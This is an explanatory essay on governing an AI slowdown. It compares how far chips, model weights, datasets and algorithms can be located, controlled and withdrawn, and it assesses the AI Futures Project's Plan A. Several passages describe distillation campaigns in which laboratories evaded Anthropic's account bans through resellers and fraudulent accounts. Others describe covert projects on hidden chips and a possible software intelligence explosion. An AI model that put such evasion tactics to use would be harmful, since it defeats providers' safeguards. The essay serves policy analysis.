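# Reversibility of AI inputs: should governance favor progress from chips or from algorithms?

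## What AI is made from, and why being able to undo it matters

Companies build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, from computer chips, data, methods, and the files of learned numbers that training produces. A government that wants to slow AI down has to act on one or more of these. They differ a great deal in how easily an inspector can find them, how much an authority can control who has them, and whether anyone can take them back once they exist. Because of these differences, people disagree about what to restrict during a slowdown. Some would let the supply of chips keep growing and hold better methods back, and others would do the reverse.

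### The four inputs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, use the common label "AI triad" for data, algorithms and compute, and add the skilled people who put the three together. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. It comes from specialized chips in data centers, similar to the graphics card in a gaming computer. Data is the material a system learns from, such as an encyclopedia article or a photograph on a public website. An algorithm is a method, such as long division, which gives the same answer as repeatedly subtracting the divisor but in far fewer steps.

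The fourth input, a trained model's weights, starts out as a product of the other three. The weights are a large set of numbers produced by training and stored in a file that people can copy. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or use it as the starting point for a new one.

Training sets a model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts text, and the training program adjusts the weights a little after each batch of predictions to improve the next ones. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the program strengthens whatever led to good results. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to write code, solve science problems and behave helpfully, among other things.

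Running a model is separate from training it. The weights normally stay fixed, and the chips use them to compute a reply to each request. A developer can run many copies at once, but each needs its own chips. So a stock of chips limits both how big a training run can be and how many copies of the finished model can run at the same time.

### Two ways to get a tenfold gain

Researchers often combine chips and methods in one quantity:

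effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations the chips carry out. Algorithmic efficiency is how much each operation achieves relative to an older method, whose efficiency is set at 1. Multiplying the two gives effective compute, so a laboratory with 100 units of physical compute and an efficiency of 1 has 100 units of effective compute. It can reach 1,000 by getting ten times as many chips, by finding a method that needs a tenth of the computing for the same result, or by increasing both physical compute and efficiency a little more than threefold.

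AI has progressed through both more compute and better algorithms. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) estimate in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the compute behind leading AI systems grew 350-million-fold over 13 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that, over a decade, raw compute contributed seven factors of ten to AI progress and better algorithms more than four. On that estimate, algorithms supplied over a third of the gain, counted in factors of ten, and chips supplied the rest.

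Algorithmic efficiency is the harder of the two to measure because nobody can count it directly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that each year developers need about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. The researchers used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D, so that score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent and α is a slope that differs from test to test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers then compared each model's capability with the compute it had used, and attributed the improvement that compute didn't explain to software. At a sixfold annual rate, a laboratory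 that never bought another chip would have its tenfold gain in about 15 months.

That last calculation assumes the two factors are independent, which is doubtful. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models investment in compute as contributing to algorithmic progress, presumably because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If that is right, a cap on chips also slows algorithmic progress.

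Efficiency also varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments on a series of well-known improvements. Most of them helped small and large training runs equally, but together those gave less than a tenfold gain, roughly 10 percent of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the rest came from scale-dependent algorithms, which help only, or mostly, when a developer uses a lot of compute. Such a method might double a small project's efficiency and multiply a large one's by ten. The formula still holds in each case, but a single efficiency figure for the whole world doesn't show how much the gains differ between projects.

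With those cautions, the formula separates the two kinds of progress in dispute. Hardware-led progress is growth in capability that comes mainly from more compute, while rules restrict progress in algorithms. Software-led progress comes mainly from better algorithms, while rules restrict growth in compute.

### Finding, controlling and taking back

An input is locatable if an outsider can find out where it is and how much of it there is, controllable if an authority can decide who gets it and for what purpose, and reversible if someone can withdraw it after it has come into use. A power station has all three properties to a high degree, while a recipe printed in a newspaper has almost none of them. In Sastry and colleagues' account, chips are much like the power station, and data, algorithms and trained models are more like the recipe.

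Much of the disagreement over chips comes from confusing technical and political reversibility. An input is technically reversible if someone can physically withdraw it, and politically reversible if the people in charge would choose to, given the consequences they would face. Engineers can shut down or blow up a data center, but hospitals, banks and employers may depend on it by the time they need to, so a government that is able to close it may still refuse. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, makes the similar point that controlling dangerous technologies takes administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support as well as technical competence.

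People who agree that AI should slow down already disagree about this distinction. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed Plan A, a verified US–China slowdown. Reversible progress is one of its four principles, according to the summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He doubts that either country could destroy the other's data centers fast enough, but he worries most that a country able to do so would choose not to.

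The two kinds of reversibility can also diverge over time. A data center is about as easy to demolish in its tenth year as in its first, but the decision to demolish it is much harder if the economy has come to depend on it.

### Why the ability to undo has a value

The idea that policy should favor reversible choices predates the AI debate, and economists formalized it in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. The owner of a tract of land can preserve or develop it in each of two periods, but development is permanent. Nobody knows at the start how much the land will later be worth in its natural state, but everyone finds out before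 the second period begins.

In an invented example, developing the land yields 60 in each of two periods, or 120 in all. Preserving it yields 30 in the first period and, in the second, either 130 or 10 with equal probability, depending on whether the forest turns out to hold something valuable. The second period averages 70, so preserving the land throughout is worth 100. An analyst who compares 120 with 100 will recommend development. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, including him, worked this way.

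The comparison leaves out a third option, which is to wait. An owner who waits collects 30, then preserves the forest if it proves valuable (130) and develops it if it does not (60). The expected value is 30 + ½ × 130 + ½ × 60 = 125, compared with 120 for developing immediately, the better of the first two options. Waiting is worth more because the owner chooses after learning whether the forest is valuable.

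Economists call the worth of that knowledge quasi-option value. In Fisher's notation it is E[max] − max E, the average result of choosing the best action after learning the facts minus the best average result from choosing beforehand. In the example that is 95 − 70 = 25. It is never negative, and it does not depend on the owner being risk-averse. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes it as the value of learning, given that the decision maker has postponed the project. It does not always justify waiting, and it does here only because 25 exceeds the 20 by which immediate development beat permanent preservation.

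Now suppose that the owner can restore the forest after developing it, at a cost of 10. Developing at once yields 60. If the forest then turns out to be valuable, the owner restores it and gets 130 − 10 = 120. Otherwise, the owner keeps the development and gets another 60. The expected total is 60 + ½ × 120 + ½ × 60 = 150, compared with 125 from waiting. Developing first is better as long as restoration costs less than 60. But if the owner's successors would refuse to restore the forest whatever they learned, the ability to restore it adds no value, so developing first is worth only 120 and waiting is better again.

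The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes the limits of option value. The argument for delay requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a real prospect of learning, so a delay that brings no new information gains nothing. Few things are perfectly irreversible; a felled primary forest, for example, may grow back as a different kind of forest. Waiting can also do permanent harm. In the OECD's example of global warming, money spent on control may be impossible to recover, but the damage from delay may also be irreversible. AI policy faces a similar problem, because a large stock of chips may prove politically impossible to remove and a leaked algorithm is technically impossible to recall, so neither path simply keeps options open.

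### Early ignorance, late rigidity

The British scholar David Collingridge came to a similar concern from the history of technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote a passage on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

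Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could foresee lead in gasoline or air pollution. Decades later the harms were plain, but roads, suburbs and whole industries had grown up around it. Collingridge thought better forecasting would not solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and fix at little expense. Genus and Stirling apply this to design, arguing that many small units leave more options than a few very large ones that depend on specialized, expensive infrastructure. AI data centers are of the second kind.

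Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a weakness in this advice. Flexibility costs money, and to decide how much of it to buy, a planner needs some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could know early on. Croy concluded more modestly that when little is known, some of the paths people pursue should be easy to correct, but not necessarily all of them. The same objection applies to AI. The amount worth spending on reversibility is proportional to the danger it guards against, so people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how much to spend.

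### Slowing down

A slowdown is a deliberate, enforced reduction in how fast AI capability grows, by one state or by agreement among several. Laboratories have begun to discuss pacing themselves. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits, based partly on how well models predict text, that no laboratory would cross until it could understand and monitor its systems to an agreed standard. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own figures and a list of the measure's weaknesses. Text prediction measures a model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. A limit on it would leave open whether laboratories approached that limit with more chips or with better methods.

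The choice matters because whatever accumulates under the limits can be used if they end. A compute overhang is existing compute that nobody yet uses to raise capability. If an agreement caps every training run at 100 units while the world's stock of chips grows to 10,000, someone with access to the whole stock could begin a run a hundred times larger on the day the agreement collapses. Davidson calls this "dry tinder". He points out that methods can accumulate in the same way if researchers publish algorithms that the rules forbid anyone to use.

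Davidson fears a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms very quickly without needing new chips. Once AI systems doing research find a more efficient method, the same chips can support more or better AI researchers, who find the next improvement sooner. Nobody knows whether this loop would speed up or stall. Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on a model that rules out such an explosion, and Davidson acknowledges that a shortage of compute might prevent one. If one can happen, though, a larger stock of chips would make it faster by running more AI researchers at once.

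A government could try to halt every input at once. If it allows some progress to continue, from which input should that progress come?

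## How chips, weights, datasets and algorithms compare

The choice depends partly on which inputs a government could physically take back if it chose badly, whether or not it would want to.

### Chips

According to Sastry and colleagues, chips are easier to govern than the other inputs because authorities can detect them, exclude people from using them and count them, and because a handful of companies control the supply.

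Large AI projects are fairly easy to detect because they need many chips in one place, and those chips use a lot of electricity. For example, Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each eight-chip system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. A company would struggle to hide that much power use, or the building, which can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, existed in 2023.

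Satellite images show a building but little about the work inside. To learn whether a data center is training a model or processing payrolls, an inspector needs records from the operator, which raises privacy problems. An owner could also hide chips underground or inside a factory, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024. If developers learn to spread training across many small sites, large buildings will become a less reliable sign of training.

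Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. The holder can disconnect a customer, and can expel hackers once it detects them. Chips are also rival goods, meaning that two laboratories can't use the same computing power at the same time. But the holder has this control, so a government that wants to cut off a laboratory has to go through the company that owns the chips or seize them. It can do neither with smuggled or hidden chips that it doesn't know about.

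Counting matters because an agreement needs a limit that both sides can check. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Algorithms have no comparable unit, and the number of new methods a laboratory declares would be a poor measure of what its models can do.

The chip supply chain is very concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics chips. A new entrant could not catch up quickly, because the printing machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

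Reversibility follows fairly directly from the four properties, though it is not one of them. An authority that can find and count chips can check that someone has removed them. The concentrated supply chain determines whether the removal lasts, because destroying chips achieves little if the owner can buy replacements the next month.

Chips also go out of use without government action. Some fail, and owners retire others when newer chips do the same work with less electricity. This would reverse a build-up only slowly. Suppose that factories stop making AI chips and 10 percent of the remaining ones fail each year. After seven years, 48 percent are still running. Obsolescence would remove few of them, because owners would keep using old chips if they couldn't buy better ones.

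As some chips wear out, better algorithms would make the remaining ones more useful. At the sixfold annual gain in efficiency that Epoch AI estimated, a stock of chips that shrank by 10 percent in a year would end the year with 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 times its initial effective compute. Effective compute would fall only if algorithmic efficiency grew by less than about 11 percent a year. Waiting for chips to wear out would therefore reverse progress only if rules also nearly stopped algorithms from improving.

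Knowledge of how to make chips outlasts the chips themselves. A country that demolished its data centers would still have its chip designs, factories and engineers, and could replace the data centers within a few years. To prevent this, it would have to restrict the factories too.

### Weights

Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, but the result is a file. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, which an inspector could easily miss. Copying the file, unlike stealing a chip, leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Deleting one copy does not affect the others.

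The best-known leak involved Meta's language model LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The leak apparently took only one recipient passing the file on, with no break-in. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then many people had the file, and within weeks hobbyists were running versions of the model on ordinary laptops.

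Companies also publish weights on purpose. Anyone may download these "open-weight" models, and Chinese developers in particular have embraced them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A company that regrets a release can take the file off its own website, but neither it nor a government can recall the copies on other people's computers. An agreement to slow down could prevent new releases, but earlier models would remain available to anyone with enough chips to run them.

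Chips still limit what people can do with a leaked model. A few dozen may be enough to run one copy, but serving a large public takes thousands of chips in specialized data centers. An authority that controls those data centers can restrict how many copies run at once, though it can't make the leaked model disappear. This would substantially limit the danger from a model that is harmful when many copies run, such as one that does AI research. It would help much less against a model that could do serious harm as a single copy.

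A company keeps more control over a model when the weights stay on its own servers. Customers send requests and get replies without ever receiving the weights, and the company can ban a customer, add safeguards overnight or switch the model off for everyone. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models "medium" for excludability, which is a reasonable average of two very different situations. A model that stays on its developer's servers is about as reversible as the servers are, but once a copy gets out through hacking, an insider or a deliberate release, there is no practical way to withdraw it.

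### Leakage without theft

Customers can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions or tasks, collects the replies, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill those models.

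Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns against its model Claude by the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The laboratories exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was under 700 messages per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the messages. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

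The campaigns also qualify the claim that a company can cut off access to its servers. Anthropic did not sell access to Claude in China. The laboratories bought it through resellers that ran large networks of accounts, one with more than 20,000 at a time, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. A company can easily close an account, but it may have to keep closing new ones to shut out a determined buyer.

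Anthropic has an interest here, as it competes with these laboratories and cites the campaigns as a reason for stricter export controls on chips. Sources disagree about how much of Chinese progress distillation explains. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report that draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, quotes a US official's view that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap with American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying distillation was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official offered a measurement.

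Distillation can require surprisingly little data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But distillation transfers only selected skills from a leading model, and the student model needs chips for its own training, AsiaOne reports.

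Companies can slow distillation. The Chinese laboratory Z.AI planned to release a model called GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one person's account of one delay. The same article reports that Z.AI released a different model that month, with 750 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). The company says the model's new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, better methods made up for some of what Z.AI lost through the safeguards.

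Safeguards also work only on answers that nobody has collected yet. The answers a distiller already has are an ordinary dataset, which it can store, copy and use repeatedly to train new models.

### Datasets

Much of the text that developers use for pretraining comes from public websites. Anyone can copy it, and many organizations have. Removing the original does nothing about copies that people have already downloaded, which Sastry and colleagues call the "copy problem." Everyone knows this text exists, but an inspector is unlikely to find out who holds which parts of it. A slowdown that relied on withdrawing the text of the internet as it stood in 2023 would fail because nobody can retrieve all the copies.

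Reinforcement learning uses a different kind of data. It needs tasks and a way to check the results, such as a broken program and a set of tests that pass only when the model has fixed it. Good tasks are expensive because skilled people have to write or at least check them. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for the whole data-labeling business in 2023, which includes everything from tagging photographs to grading a model's answers. A company that pays for a collection of these tasks has good reason to keep it secret, and can keep it from rivals about as well as it can its weights.

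The expense of building a private dataset protects it only while rivals have no cheaper way to get something similar. They may have one that doesn't require copying any files, since a capable model can write and grade tasks as well as solve them. Anthropic believes that some of the campaigns against Claude were meant to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide.

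Governments have some experience of taking data back. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to delete improperly obtained data and the models they built with it. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over illegal profits. The FTC first ordered it in 2019, in a case over data that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had taken from Facebook users. That order covered any algorithms or equations that originated "in whole or in part" from the data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Another law firm, Locke Lord (2024), lists later orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the location-data company X-Mode and the software company Avast.

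The Everalbum case best shows what such an order achieves. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition for most users without asking them, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The settlement, which became final in 2021, required Everalbum to delete these photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' uploads. The order covered any model the company had developed even partly from users' biometric information.

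By then the company had closed the app, in August 2020, and a month later had released a new face-recognition model under the name Paravision. In a statement quoted by Biometric Update, the company said that the new model used no data from Ever's users and that the order reflected "a change that has already taken place". A later compliance report from Paravision describes a continuing business that sells face recognition to police, defense and intelligence agencies, among others. The order could require the company to destroy particular files, but the company kept its engineers and whatever they had learned from building the first model, and it remained free to build another from different data.

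Deleting data and models is a weaker remedy the longer it is delayed. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. In April 2026, after the FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company, Clarifai certified that it had deleted the photos and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Models trained on the photos could have been in use for more than a decade. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that nobody knows whether models derived from Clarifai's survive elsewhere, although Clarifai says it never shared the photos with third parties.

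The FTC generally requires companies to destroy whole models because removing one dataset's influence from a finished model is hard. Deleting photos from a company's storage doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between deleting the data, destroying the model, and "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it behaves more as if it had never been trained on the data. Unlearning would in principle be cheaper and more precise than destroying a model. But training mixes the effects of all the examples together, and even their order affects the final weights, so no part of the model corresponds to a particular photo.

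Destroying a model is a tolerable remedy for a small face-recognition company, but a leading language model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and learned from billions of documents. A rule that covers models built "in part" from bad data could require destroying such a model because of one collection. The FTC's orders also relied on conditions that a slowdown would often lack. They applied to a known company, within reach of US courts, that held the copies itself and could tell which models came from which data. Data and models are reversible to a useful degree under those conditions, but a foreign laboratory or an anonymous group of downloaders would meet almost none of them.

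### Algorithms and skill

Some algorithms are short enough to explain in a research paper. Once a paper is public, the copy problem applies in full, and an inspector visiting a data center could not see which methods its computers were using. Patents, contracts and criminal law discourage people from copying ideas, but they work badly across borders and mostly restrain people who would have complied anyway.

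Governments have tried to hold back ideas before. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s. In 1979 the US Department of Energy sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The lawsuit failed, and it made matters worse by drawing attention to the article and, in effect, officially confirming some of the author's guesses. A volunteer for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed technical report on hydrogen bombs, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

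That history supports the common view that nobody can undo knowledge, but the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that this view is partly wrong even for the bomb. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and send to one another, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people can't fully put into words and usually pass on in person. Explicit knowledge that many people have stored is practically impossible to lose, but skills decay without practice and die out if nobody teaches them to a successor. If designing a bomb takes tacit skill, then after a long enough break, later designers would have the documents but not the ability, and would have to reinvent much of it.

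Their first evidence is the work at Los Alamos during the Second World War. By early 1943 physicists had worked out the idea of an atomic bomb, and some thought the rest would be easy. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the article, the first plan was to staff the laboratory with six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of around 3,000. They had to learn how to purify and shape uranium and plutonium, cast high explosives without cracks or bubbles, and set off dozens of charges at almost the same instant. Halfway through, they found that plutonium from reactors would explode too early in the gun-like design they had planned for it, and had to switch to a much harder one.

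The spread of the atomic bomb supports the same conclusion. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full support, took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on that project. Iraq bought furnaces, precision instruments and computer programs from Western companies, but still had no working design when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

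These cases don't test the argument cleanly, because the delays could owe as much to shortages of material as to missing skill. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor in 1981 forced Iraq onto a harder route to bomb material. More direct evidence comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who insisted that even programs of up to a million lines of code could not replace judgment. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 percent of it.

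MacKenzie also gives three reasons not to overstate the conclusion. People now know that a bomb is possible, which alone makes a second attempt easier. Some of the relevant skill exists outside weapons programs, for instance in nuclear power stations and in mining, which also uses shaped explosions. And there may be a simpler way to make a crude bomb that no government has bothered to try. He claims that tacit knowledge slows a new effort, perhaps enough for intelligence agencies to notice it in time.

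AI development very likely depends on tacit skill too. A paper can describe a method but leave out the failed attempts, the settings that happened to work and the experience of keeping tens of thousands of chips running together for weeks. Someone could steal the code for a large training run, but it may be hard to use without the people who wrote it or the hardware they wrote it for. Governments can't measure this skill well, and in a free society they should not have much control over where skilled people work. Sastry and colleagues accordingly rate talent low for quantifiability and medium for the other properties.

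Skill may not have been the main barrier, though. The first groups to reproduce OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had plenty of compute, or large grants from organizations that did. This evidence is weak, because well-funded groups can also hire good engineers, but it suggests that published ideas and enough chips were most of what a group needed.

MacKenzie's three reservations also apply more strongly to AI than to nuclear weapons. Hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot, so nobody doubts that one is possible. Much of the skill needed to build one overlaps with ordinary software engineering, which no slowdown would stop. There is also a simpler route, which is to start from open weights that anyone can copy for free, unlike a bomb. A new project that does this can skip much of the work its engineers might have forgotten how to do.

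The time scales also differ. MacKenzie suggests that the skill might vanish after a break of about two generations. A slowdown in AI might last a few years, and the same engineers would still be around afterward, a little out of practice. A model trained to do AI research would also hold some of their skill in its weights, so that knowledge could outlast the engineers and would be as hard to withdraw as any other file.

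What remains of the argument applies mainly to work at large scale. Weapons designers relied on nuclear tests to find errors in their calculations, and many of them dreaded a permanent ban on testing. A cap on large training runs could have a similar effect on AI engineers, because small experiments don't reveal every problem that appears in a big run. A developer who loses the chips may still know a scale-dependent algorithm, but gets little out of it and can't easily test improvements to it.

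To that extent, taking away chips also takes away some algorithmic progress, whereas suppressing a method removes no chips. MacKenzie reached a comparable view about the bomb. He wanted policymakers to pay more attention to tacit skill and to persuading countries that they are safer without nuclear weapons, but he still treated control of uranium and plutonium as the key part of the existing system. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials and institutions.

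Some weights are much easier to withdraw than others, and the same is true of datasets and algorithms, so a single rating for each category would be misleading.

| Input | Can an inspector find it? | Can its holder keep others out? | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in large data centers | Usually, from the buildings and power use | Yes | Yes, but factories can replace them |
| Weights on a company's servers | Partly, with the company's cooperation | Mostly, though distillation transfers some skills | Yes, unless a copy has escaped |
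| Released or leaked weights | Rarely | No | No, but limits on chips restrict how many copies run |
| Public text | The text, yes; who holds copies, rarely | No | No |
| Private training tasks | Only with the company's cooperation | Mostly, until models can write similar tasks | From a known company within a court's reach, but not from copies elsewhere |
| Published ideas | Their use, rarely | No | No |
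| Know-how and large engineering systems | Partly, through the people and organizations involved | Partly, since people change jobs | Slowly, if people stop practicing |
| Scale-dependent algorithms | Indirectly, through the chips they need | The idea, only while it is secret; the benefit, by limiting chips | The idea, no; most of the benefit, by removing chips |

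## The case for letting chips grow and holding algorithms back

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, bases its proposal, Plan A, on the fact that a government can demolish a data center but can't make people forget an idea. If AI improves during a slowdown, the group wants most of the improvement to come from larger training runs on more chips, while regulators hold new algorithms back. The world would keep building data centers under Plan A, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized it as a prescription to slow everything down.

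### Plan A in outline

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story running to 2040. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their four co-authors recommend the plan but don't expect governments to adopt it. They predict that if governments did, events would go roughly as the story describes.

In the story, the US and China agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. With the deal, superintelligence arrives in 2040; the AI Futures Project writes that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists three aims of the deal besides keeping progress reversible: to prohibit very fast progress driven by automated AI research, to publish what happens in the leading training data centers, and to let companies in several countries reach similar levels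 of capability.

*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan, explains how the deal would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips, mostly through the size of data centers and manufacturers' sales records, and expect to find 98.5 percent of them. All these chips go to licensed data centers that inspectors from the other country can enter. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models there, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit, at about the level of the best human experts, and use the resulting AIs to help make superintelligence safe.

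The authors could have proposed stopping AI research altogether, an option they call Plan S, but they prefer some progress because they doubt that any deal would last. The nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia held for a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If the AI deal is likely to fail eventually, the two countries need to get something out of it first. One of the authors thinks the necessary safety research might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, so only large numbers of capable AIs could finish it in time. The countries would have to build those AIs during the slowdown, with more chips, better algorithms or both.

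### "No way to undo that"

The main argument for using chips is that a new data center doesn't help covert projects, which are secret AI efforts that break the agreement by using hidden chips. But according to Plan A, a new paradigm, or fundamentally different way of building AI, would go straight to them, and "there's no way to undo that."

Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with them. That delay makes a slow, supervised approach possible. Inspectors can protect it by finding hidden chips, but whenever a more efficient algorithm leaks, the chips they haven't found become more useful.

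Some algorithms would help a covert project much less than others. A better network design or training procedure fits in a research paper and works for anyone. A huge library of training tasks is harder to pass on, as is software designed around particular hardware. Algorithms that help mainly at large scale can do little for a small project even if they spread freely. When regulators allow algorithmic progress under Plan A, they would steer companies toward methods that would help a covert project less.

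The argument is weakest against a breakthrough that works on modest hardware. If somebody discovered how to build a dangerous AI with a few hundred chips, watching the large data centers would hardly help. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one participant replied that such sudden improvements seem to be rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. This is some evidence, but it is weaker for a world in which millions of expert-level AIs could work on the problem. Plan A would have to keep them from working on it, so regulators would have to judge which research is dangerous.

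In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the group describes a possible version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms, and concedes that this version would be easier to enforce.

### A tenfold gain, made in two ways

Suppose legal projects hold 100 units of compute and a covert project holds 3. The ratio comes from a member of the plan's team, who wrote under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. All projects start with an algorithmic efficiency of 1, so effective compute is also 100 and 3.

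The legal projects now raise their effective compute tenfold. If they do it with chips, they build 900 more units and have 1,000. The covert project gains no chips or methods, so it still has 3. If the deal then collapses and the two countries destroy the new chips, the legal projects return to 100.

If the legal projects use algorithms instead, they keep their 100 units of compute and raise their efficiency to 10, which also gives them 1,000. But the algorithms leak, and the covert project now has 3 × 10 = 30. There are no new chips to destroy when the deal collapses, so both figures stay the same.

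| Effective compute | Legal projects | Covert project | Legal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 3 | 33 times |
| After a tenfold gain from chips | 1,000 | 3 | 333 times |
| After destroying the new chips | 100 | 3 | 33 times |
| After a tenfold gain from leaked algorithms | 1,000 | 30 | 33 times |
| After the deal collapses, with no new chips to destroy | 1,000 | 30 | 33 times |

The leaked algorithms leave the legal projects' lead unchanged, but a covert project can do harm without being ahead. If 30 units are enough to build a dangerous model, the covert project can build one after the leak and could not before. The legal projects also stop at an agreed ceiling, so a covert project that keeps improving can catch up with them.

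The legal projects could try to reverse the algorithmic gain by destroying some of their original chips. To get back to 100 units of effective compute, they would have to destroy 90 of their 100 units of physical compute. The covert project would still have 30 units of effective compute, so the legal projects' lead would shrink from 33 times to about 3 times.

The example makes chip growth look more reversible than it is. If the legal projects train a model on 1,000 units, its weights will survive the removal of the new chips, and the remaining 100 units could still run some copies of it. To return fully to the starting point, the countries would also have to delete the new weights or keep them locked up.

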